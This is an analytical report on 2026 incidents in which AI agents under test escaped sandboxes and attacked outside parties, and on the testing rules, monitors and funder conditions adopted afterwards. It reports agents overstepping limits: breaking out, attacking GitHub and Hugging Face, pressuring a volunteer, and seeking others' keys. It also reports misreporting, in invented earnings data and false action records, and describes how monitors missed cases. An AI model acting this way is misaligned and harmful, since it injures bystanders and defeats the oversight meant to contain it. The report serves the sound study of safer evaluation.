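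An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to the Gemini incident and to similar ones with other companies' models. A source told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. An AI company that hires an evaluator can easily assume that the evaluator has checked the sandbox, while the evaluator assumes that the company knows what is open. Because Irregular served several laboratories, the same mistake affected all of them.

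### When a barrier fails and when there is none

The state of the barrier differed between the cases, and so did the time before the developer or tester discovered what had happened.

| Case | Internet access | Who discovered it | Time until the developer or tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents broke through | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Nine days |
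| Anthropic, first three incidents | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About seven months |
| AISI | Granted on purpose | AISI's security team | Three days |
| Google | Left open by mistake | Not public; Irregular told laboratories in late July | About two months |

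A rule requiring evaluators to use a sealed sandbox would have done little at OpenAI, which believed it was already using one. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier and an earlier decision to stop. The same rule would have worked in Irregular's tests if somebody had checked the connection.

AISI's case is more troubling for anyone who hopes to rely on research custom, because AISI was following that custom when it gave its agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It already had its own sandboxing guidelines and finer network controls, and it used those controls in all its other evaluations.

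OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test. The disclosure gave AISI a public reason to re-examine its test. Four days was enough time to pause the test, though not long for an institution to change its methods. Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July but did not publish its findings until a week later. No common rule required evaluators to pause after a serious incident elsewhere.

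AISI's wording suggests that nobody made a new decision to expose strangers to Mythos 5, and that people carried on with an earlier decision about weaker models. An old custom like this can be harder to correct than a mistake, because a new employee who sees an open connection has no reason to object when everyone in the field leaves it open on purpose.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If they are right, evaluators mainly need better sandboxes and more careful checks. But if the models' behavior also contributed, developers have to change how they train the models, because a model that ignores the limits of its task in a test could also do so outside one.

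Anthropic's initial view was close to the experts'. On 30 July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It had told Claude there was no internet, so Claude had some reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

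By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: they seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet settled how much the models had understood.

On 9 September it said that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because it had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. It now described the models' behaviour as misaligned, and was most worried about Mythos 5.

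The change followed from a series of experiments. Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the original run and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. So it could read the evidence correctly, but didn't do so once it was committed to a plan.

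Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not noticeably change what the model did. It gave up its original route only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier.

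The replays also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account. The research model had originally stopped when it identified its target as real, but in most replays it continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original result may have been luck.

The September account is more convincing than the first one because Anthropic tested the model's explanation instead of accepting it. Its weaknesses are that the replays took place in simulated environments, other AI models graded most of the answers, and Anthropic did all the work itself. Anthropic also still believes the operational explanation, that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been closed off as intended.

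The other cases suggest that both explanations are partly right. AISI gave all seven models open internet access, but Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so differences between the models seem to matter, even after allowing for the links between the runs. How testers set up a model clearly matters too. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

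AISI takes a similar position. It accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that nearly impossible tasks probably push models towards rule-breaking. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. OpenAI's Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, also told Fried and Sabin that the cause was "a combination" of weak controls and capabilities that had grown faster than expected.

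OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, and several of them happened outside hacking exercises. In one, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model looked for other people's access keys online and then invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Nobody had asked these models to attack anything, which makes it harder to blame the whole problem on tests that tell a model to break into a system.

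Google's view that its model behaved appropriately is the hardest to assess. Gemini stopped when it detected its mistake, which is better than Opus 4.7 did. But Anthropic said much the same about its research model in July, before running the replays. Without comparable experiments on Gemini, outsiders can't tell whether it would usually stop.

### How many incidents went unnoticed?

These cases give no reliable estimate of how often tests go wrong. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The reviews covered different models, tasks and conditions, and Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, so neither rate would predict much about another laboratory's tests.

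The incidents also have fewer separate causes than the number of companies suggests. All four of Anthropic's took place in environments from its evaluation partner Irregular. Google's came from Irregular too, as did Meta's, according to The Verge. The cases therefore come mainly from three testing set-ups, at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, and are poor evidence about evaluators who work differently.

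Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching for them, and it began to search only after OpenAI's disclosure. The affected organisations it first contacted had not noticed anything. A developer that never searched its records could honestly report no incidents, so the public cases may reflect which developers searched as much as whose tests were dangerous.

Even a thorough search can miss things, partly because people cannot read millions of transcripts and have to rely on AI models to do it. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on its first three incidents, the monitor missed the one with Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. At OpenAI, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained false records of what an agent had done. The examples METR saw were small tests that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out better disguised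 ones.

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible, which chose what to publish and when. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. AISI also intends to ask METR for a review. If that goes ahead, all three organisations that have published detailed accounts will have turned to the same outside investigator.

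## What rules did laboratories and evaluators set for testing after the incidents?

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each published changes to how they run dangerous tests. AISI and OpenAI wrote rules mainly for themselves. Anthropic also wrote rules for the outsiders who test its models, which it could do because they need something only Anthropic can give them.

### The power to refuse a model

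Developers normally keep an unreleased model on their own servers and give outside evaluators access through a connection they can close. A developer can therefore set conditions in advance and refuse access to anyone who rejects them. These terms do not need a law to enforce them, because an evaluator that breaks them risks being denied access to the next model.

Developers sometimes refuse to submit models for testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI could do little about it. The institute relies on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

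So a developer can use access terms to keep careless testers away from its model, but it can also refuse careful ones for commercial reasons or because it dislikes their findings, and it doesn't have to explain why.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Anthropic published its practices for outside testers on 31 August, after it had resumed external cyber tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The practices fall into four categories.

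**Isolation.** By default, evaluators should run every cyber test inside a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and evaluators should keep the keys to that connection outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. They should verify this setup before each evaluation. That check would probably have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments.

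Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the evaluator's account at a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected the mistake the same day. The mistake was evidently easier to fix than to notice, because models had been getting out through Irregular's environments since January.

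When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its task. Anthropic gives no figure for "reliably".

Before the run, the evaluator should have the model test the sandbox. The model looks for flaws in the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this test closely, with internet access turned off and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

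Anthropic wants evaluators to do this at length, because a test may involve thousands of runs. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping in each independent run, twenty trial attempts have about a 2% chance of revealing the flaw, while a test of 1,000 runs has about a 63% chance of at least one escape. A short trial would therefore give false reassurance. Evaluators can use a benchmark for sandbox escapes that AISI introduced in March 2026 instead of designing their own trial.

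The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task tend to look for workarounds, as OpenAI and AISI both found in July. Confirming this is difficult for frontier models because testers deliberately choose tasks that no model has solved yet. A worked solution by a human expert would prove that the task is solvable, at some expense.

Every prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network the model is allowed to use. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Claims about the environment can be false, as happened in Irregular's tests.

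AISI's simulated test of Astra showed how much the wording of an instruction matters. But an instruction's effect may wear off during a run. When Anthropic replayed its own incident, the effect of a reminder about scope wore off within a few steps. Many of these tests last for hours, so evaluators should probably repeat the limits during them, although the practices do not explicitly include this step.

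A live monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the test. The monitor can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules, and it needs to be given the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic's internal version also blocks the action before it takes effect.

An AI monitor can make the same mistake as the model it monitors, as one of Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. A fixed rule to end any run that contacts the internet doesn't have this weakness, at least in tests where internet access is supposed to be off. Monitoring a model's reasoning also requires the developer to supply that reasoning, and much of it was missing when AISI tested Astra on long tasks.

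### Whom the practices bind

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. They apply in full when one of these organisations runs cyber tests with its own software and sandboxes. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

Customers who use a model with its safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5, are exempt, which is reasonable because those safeguards are meant to block prohibited cyber activity as it happens. Some partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and this gap is more worrying. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing separate practices for these partners, although Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

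The practices also focus on hacking exercises, but several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September happened during other work, such as a search for earnings figures. The practices do not seem to cover an outside tester who gives an unreleased Claude model an office task on the open internet with its cyber safeguards on.

Anthropic published no way to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring the practices. It says it "asked" testers to follow them, though IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company will require testers to commit. Under the published text, an evaluator does not have to prove that its sandbox was sealed or tell Anthropic when a monitor has ended a run, but private contracts may require more.

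The obvious penalty for a breach is loss of access, but a developer can impose it only if it finds out. Anthropic is well placed to detect breaches because the model's inputs and outputs during an outside test pass through Anthropic's servers, which is how it could search its old runs in July. Before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after testing.

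If Anthropic read all of them as they arrived, it could enforce its practices fairly well. But it would also be watching how outsiders examine its product, which is contrary to the ideal in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Evaluators have good reasons to object to this. An automatic alarm that told the developer only that an agent had reached the internet might satisfy both sides, but Anthropic has not proposed one.

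### How AISI restarted its tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. By 1 October it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluations, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI says it has made all three changes it had promised to make before restarting the most dangerous tests.

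First, AISI said in its August report that it would treat internet access as something to be "actively justified rather than a default". An employee who wants an open connection now has to make the case for it, so AISI is less likely to keep relying on an old judgement about weaker models. The report does not specify what counts as a sufficient reason or who can reject one.

AISI also added finer controls to its simulated networks, so that staff can give agents access to only part of the internet. It had opened the connection in July to let agents download tools. To be useful, the controls have to distinguish downloading from posting. A list of approved websites would not have made the connection safe, because developers share many tools on GitHub, where the agents also did much of their damage.

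The second change is real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. AISI had no such monitoring in July.

The third change is to test design. AISI now wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. It says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Staff also check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

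This last change addresses more than technical faults. On 7 July, less than three weeks before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published an account of using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Such a search is worth doing, but it would not have flagged the open connection as a mistake, because AISI had opened it on purpose.

AISI still studied dangerous behaviour during the weeks of the pause by running its simulated test of Astra. A tester can therefore stop its most dangerous work and keep learning about such behaviour, though AISI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough.

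### OpenAI's changes inside the company

Most of OpenAI's new rules apply to its own computers, because its agents broke out of them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work that could run code or reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. It also cut back permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

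The strictest controls applied to Astra and other cyber-related work. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold on 18 August. A new monitoring system sent suspicious activity to automated investigators and was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. That is much faster than the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents in July, but at the pace of the July attack, agents would take more than a hundred actions in half an hour.

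By November the company had gone further. On the 18th it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's life from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the rules:

- OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes.
- Monitors track everything that its most advanced research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
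- A system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room itself fails, the most advanced models' output stops too.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before release.

These rules have been tested in practice once. In September, monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. Isolation had also failed in June, but when an alert led staff to agents that were messaging each other, the on-call team advised that the run could continue. The account is OpenAI's own and covers only one episode, but it is the best evidence so far that the incidents changed how a laboratory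 responds to an alert.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The company also delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet satisfy its safety standards. A company under heavy competitive pressure could easily decide to cut back the monitoring to save that 20%, and outsiders might not know.

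OpenAI's changes deal much less with outside testers than Anthropic's do. OpenAI says that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. But EconoTimes' summary mentions no conditions for how those testers must isolate a model, and no procedure for reviewing requests to test one with its safeguards off. The difference follows from where each company's incidents happened. Anthropic's took place in a contractor's environment, so it wrote rules for contractors. Each company fixed what had failed in its own case, but an outside tester of an OpenAI model could still repeat Irregular's mistake.

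### Attempts at a common standard

An evaluator that works for several developers, as Irregular does, may have to follow different rules for each. Common rules would be simpler and would make it harder for a developer to attract testers by asking less of them. By autumn 2026, several groups had begun working on common rules.

AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, three weeks after the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for secure AI development. In it, AISI sets out which technical practices it considers most urgent and offers to develop them with companies and others. One reason it gives is that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. METR made the same point in January 2025, and the summer's incidents have made the case for it much stronger.

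The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has no power to do so, and it depends on them for models. It hopes the practices could later inform formal technical standards, which is reasonable because standards bodies usually need a working practice to write down. In the meantime, developers can take part in the discussions without adopting any of the practices.

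The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank on defence and security, started earlier and from the opposite worry. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops for it between October and December 2025, and the work drew on 39 experts in all. They wanted to give outsiders enough access for a proper test without losing control of the model. Their paper lists seven security risks:

- theft of the model
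- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

A matrix then gives a rough severity for each of these risks under six kinds of access, from sending the model questions to working with its training data or the computers it runs on. A developer and an evaluator can use it to find the serious risks in a planned test and choose protections for them. The protections can be technical, procedural or contractual, and the paper assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

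Irregular and its clients lacked that division of duties. But the paper came out in May 2026, before the incidents became public, and its seven risks don't include a tested model attacking someone outside the test. The paper calls its matrix a "living" contribution, so RUSI could add that risk.

The paper covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and Google supported the project. The funding doesn't discredit the work, which also drew on evaluators and civil society, but an effort to set terms between developers and evaluators would be more convincing if neither group funded it.

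Governments have their own forum, the international network of institutes, whose July guidance left out agent tests and sandbox configuration. AISI reports that the network's Seoul meeting, which industry and civil society attended, covered the challenges of evaluating agents. The institutes had a much stronger reason to write containment rules by the end of July, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed attacks on outsiders.

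### Reporting what went wrong

Good rules for testing depend on evaluators learning from each other's accidents, and the companies had some preparation for this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all joined the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a brief of 12 May 2026 on incident reporting and response.

The laboratories and evaluators still followed no common timetable for disclosing incidents. OpenAI told the public two days after it discovered that its agents were responsible. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents after six days, and AISI disclosed its own after seven. Google waited at least seven weeks after Irregular notified the laboratories.

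Some delay before publication is sensible, because the people affected should hear first and may need time to protect themselves. AISI notified GitHub before it published, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn users. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days before its announcement. An informal norm seems to be forming that testers stop the tests, tell those affected, and then publish a detailed account within about a week. Google told those affected but did not follow the rest of the norm.

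The laboratories also need to agree on what an incident is. AISI described 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs as one incident. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California counts at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. Google did not think it had to disclose that its model had entered three companies' systems. Until laboratories share a definition, nobody can compare their records or tell whether testing is getting safer.

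OpenAI now lets employees flag a safety incident for possible publication, and its internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An outsider who suspects an unreported incident has no equivalent way to raise it.

### Tests that access terms cannot reach

A developer can't enforce rules on its own tests by threatening to withhold the model. Anthropic has promised to follow its own practices internally, but no access agreement backs that promise. The most serious incident of the summer took place inside OpenAI, with a research model that no outsider had asked to test. Only a company's own managers, or someone with the right to inspect the company, can restrain its internal tests.

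Models with downloadable weights fall outside access terms for another reason. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can remove the safeguards, connect the model to the internet and run any test without asking the developer.

This mattered less when downloadable models were far behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, a closed model released in July 2026 will have a downloadable equal by about February 2027. Access terms would then delay careless testing of models at a given level of ability by about half a year. That is long enough to warn people and fix some weaknesses, but it is not a permanent barrier.

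### What isolation costs a test

Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. A sealed sandbox may hide abilities that depend on outside tools or information, and it may give the model another clue that it is being tested.

Restricting internet access seems to hinder tests of ability less than the field's old custom implied. When the July incident happened, AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Its agents mostly needed the internet for tools, and testers can supply these inside the sandbox or allow only downloads. Anthropic's exception also permits a live connection for tests that can't do without one.

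If a live monitor ends a run early, the tester never learns whether the model would have solved the task. If AISI's new monitoring had stopped every Mythos 5 run that went out of bounds in July, the institute would have lost the results of 9 of 43 runs. Counting those runs as failures would understate what the model can do, and leaving them out could bias the score in either direction. Evaluators need to decide beforehand how to treat such runs, and report how many there were.

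The conflict is sharpest in tests of how a model behaves without being told the limits. AISI learned how readily Astra attacks outsiders only because one version of its instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits. Anthropic's rule on scope, read literally, would forbid the same test on an unreleased Claude model, even though every system in the test was simulated and nobody outside it was at risk. A better rule would let testers leave the limits unstated when the whole environment is simulated, and require explicit limits when a mistake could affect real people.

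## What can funders require of researchers, and does it work?

A developer's access terms cover only its own unreleased models, but a grant-maker can set conditions on any test it pays for, including a test of a downloadable model that no developer controls. The grant-maker can also ask about safety while the test is still being planned and is easy to change.

### Where a funder can step in

A funder can first set requirements for researchers in the call for proposals, which announces what it wants to fund and how it will choose. A safety requirement in the call reaches every applicant, but it may change only what they write in their proposals. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme all asked applicants to describe their project's impact. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*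 (2021) points out that the criteria tended to focus on public benefit, which gave applicants little incentive to mention possible harms.

At the review stage, someone other than the applicant examines the plan. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes an ethics review of every proposal that was in line for funding. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. At least two outside experts reviewed each proposal that needed full screening, and serious or complex cases could go on to a deeper assessment.

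The grant agreement can then make the applicant's plan a contractual duty. After signing, the funder's power depends on how it pays. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, its Challenge Fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they have reported on agreed milestones. If a grantee's test went wrong, the institute could withhold the next month's money, whereas a funder that had paid everything at the start would have to ask for it back.

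A funder can learn of a problem from progress reports if it asks about safety as well as results. It can also refuse later grants, which is a serious threat to a researcher who depends on a single funder.

A funder has the most power before the first payment, but in AI that may also be when it knows least about the danger. A containment plan that was adequate for the best model in January may be inadequate for the best one in July, as AISI's own incident showed. A sensible grant agreement would therefore require the researcher to get new approval before switching to a much more capable model.

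### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The best-studied funder condition in AI research is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Stanford set it up in 2020, and the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began to withhold grants until applicants had completed it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. They wanted to cover a gap left by university ethics boards, which look at risks to study participants and so declined to review most AI projects.

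Applicants write a statement, usually about a page long, describing the risks their project could pose to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about those risks. HAI picks on merit the proposals it would like to fund and passes them to the ESR panel. At least two academics read each proposal, including one from outside the project's field. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5, meet to discuss the hardest cases, and decide which applicants must respond before HAI releases the money. The panel can recommend refusal, but HAI makes the final decision.

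Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The ESR responded by asking them to name specific countermeasures and show where these appeared in the research design. Anyone who asks AI testers for a containment plan should likewise expect arguments that the risk is unlikely.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It sent back 16 (39%), including all six large ones. Three of the seed proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

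Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, though the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All of them were willing to go through the review again. But among those whose proposals had passed straight through, 37% would do so only if the funder required it, which suggests that some of them would have skipped a voluntary review.

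The interviews suggest a smaller effect on the research itself. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was rethinking its main research question to put privacy first. Six other researchers expected the review to influence their work later. One researcher said the panel had raised a useful point about data collection, but the team had already collected the data.

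For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This figure seems more reliable than the survey because it comes from the written comments and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or gratitude.

 

The study cannot show that the review prevented any harm. It had no comparison group and didn't measure what researchers thought or did before they applied. A few interviewees had chosen this grant programme partly because of the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than their colleagues. The ESR's designers also ran the study, although they brought in outside interviewers. Most projects had barely started, so nobody could check whether the teams kept their promises.

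Some of the promises were also modest. One team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The team's reply to the panel covered data protection, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. The team then committed to explaining the privacy features in all its papers, and the panel accepted this.

The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals, representing over $67 million in research funds, according to a submission to the NSF by Stanford HAI (2024). The panel had found a risk of bias in 80% of HAI's projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, a team working on software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. The researchers consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the ESR for more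 help. In response, the ESR developed a framework for such cases.

The submission contains no figures on how many teams carried out their promised safeguards. Stanford HAI still requires an ESR statement from applicants for its current grants of up to $75,000. According to its *2026 Seed Grants*, recipients must also submit a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications. The promised safeguards are not among the listed topics, though adding them would take very little effort.

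The ESR is also limited as a check on dangerous AI tests, because the seven common risks in HAI's submission mostly concern what a technology might do once people use it. None covers harm to outsiders while an experiment is running. A panel could ask about that, but it would need someone who knew how such tests go wrong.

### How biology tied safety rules to money

Biologists have worked under funder conditions for about half a century, and those conditions began as an informal norm. In 1974, a group of prominent scientists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical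 research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

NIH gave the norm force by making its guidelines a "term and condition of award", as it describes them in a comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must register a biosafety committee and update the registration every year. It must report significant problems, violations and accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. The public can request these reports under freedom of information law. AI testers have no equivalent duty to report.

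NIH is now replacing the guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers biohazards in general, including natural pathogens. It would apply to all such research at an institution that receives any NIH funding, so a university could not avoid the rules by finding a private donor for its riskiest experiment. An AI funder could copy this by making its containment rules apply to every dangerous test a grantee runs.

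Containment rules deal mainly with accidents, but the US government has also used its grants to restrict *dual-use research*, which is legitimate work that somebody could misuse to cause harm. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It could only ask privately funded researchers to join the pause. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began reviewing proposals case by case.

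The restrictions have become much stricter since 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices, from May and June 2025, that implemented an executive order on biological research. The June notice covered terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

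In July 2026 the White House approved a permanent policy on high-risk life science research. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers the possible consequences of the research. The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. A new government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, and anyone who breaks the rules faces a five-year bar on new federal life-science grants, according to Huxiu. The government planned to implement the policy in mid-November.

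A large funder can stop research quickly, including research that should continue. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for a policy about catastrophic outbreaks, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new policy is worded so uncertainly that it could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. AI funders could easily repeat this mistake by banning grants for "dangerous capability research", which would stop many of the tests used to find out whether a model is dangerous.

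Privately funded work remains the main gap. In the July policy, the government promises only that an interagency group will explore ways to manage the risks of such work, and Huxiu notes that Congress would have to pass any new legislation. A company that takes no federal money can therefore still pay for an experiment that the government refuses to fund.

The policy mentions AI but does not restrict it in the same way. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that biologists who use AI can still get federal funding, while an interagency group monitors developments where AI and biology overlap.

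### What AI safety funders ask for

The organisations that pay for AI safety research could adopt similar conditions. Their published calls contain few of them.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has invited proposals for better tests of what AI models can do. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research. The AI developer Thinking Machines gives outside researchers up to six months of model access through its *Safety Research Grants*. AISI has its Challenge Fund and an earlier programme with UKRI, which it described in its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* guidance when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists finance together, issued an *RFP* (2024) for research on AI and biological weapons.

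In the table, "none" means the funder's public material on scope, selection and monitoring sets no such condition. Grant agreements and terms of service may add conditions.

| Funder | Hazardous tests and containment | Human participants | Disclosure of dangerous findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, capability tests | None, but offers money for work on realistic sandboxes | None | None, but offers money for work on disclosure guidance | Document the test set-up; keep some test questions private |
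| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | None | None | None | None |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | None | None | None | None |
| AI Safety Institute and UKRI, systemic safety | None | None | None | Share results and release software as open source, unless UKRI agrees otherwise |
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity | Safety protocols for immediate and later risks | Informed consent from collaborators whom the research might mislead | A plan for security-sensitive findings | Open by default; applicants must justify limits |
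| Thinking Machines, safety research | None | None | None | None |

The AI Safety Fund asks the most of researchers, probably because of the research it wanted to fund. One of its suggested projects was to measure whether a model could hide part of a weapons programme from the commercial laboratories it dealt with. A careless researcher might do this by deceiving a real laboratory, so the fund requires the laboratory's consent. A similar rule for cybersecurity tests would have covered the open-source volunteer whom an agent pressured in AISI's test, although that volunteer was a stranger and not a collaborator.

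Coefficient Giving's criteria are more worrying. It wants tests of agents that work without human guidance on tasks that would take world-class experts days or longer, and it is particularly interested in end-to-end cyberattacks. Such tests are good for finding out what a model can do, but they are also the kind that reached outsiders in 2026, and the criteria don't include containment. Researchers competing for the money therefore have a reason to make their tests harder and more realistic, but no stated reason to spend part of the budget on a second sandbox.

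Funders may still raise safety in private. Coefficient Giving assigns a grant investigator to promising proposals, and AISI has its researchers help shortlisted applicants refine theirs. These conversations may work better than a form, but applicants can't budget for a requirement they haven't seen, and other funders can't copy it. Most of these calls also came out in 2024 or 2025, before the incidents showed how badly a test could go wrong. The next round will better show what funders have learned.

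Open publication is a reasonable default for AISI's systemic grants, which are mainly about protecting hospitals, banks and other parts of society. It would be risky for a new method of drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The AI Safety Fund's publication rule is better here because applicants can argue for restrictions from the start.

### Which frontier tests depend on grants

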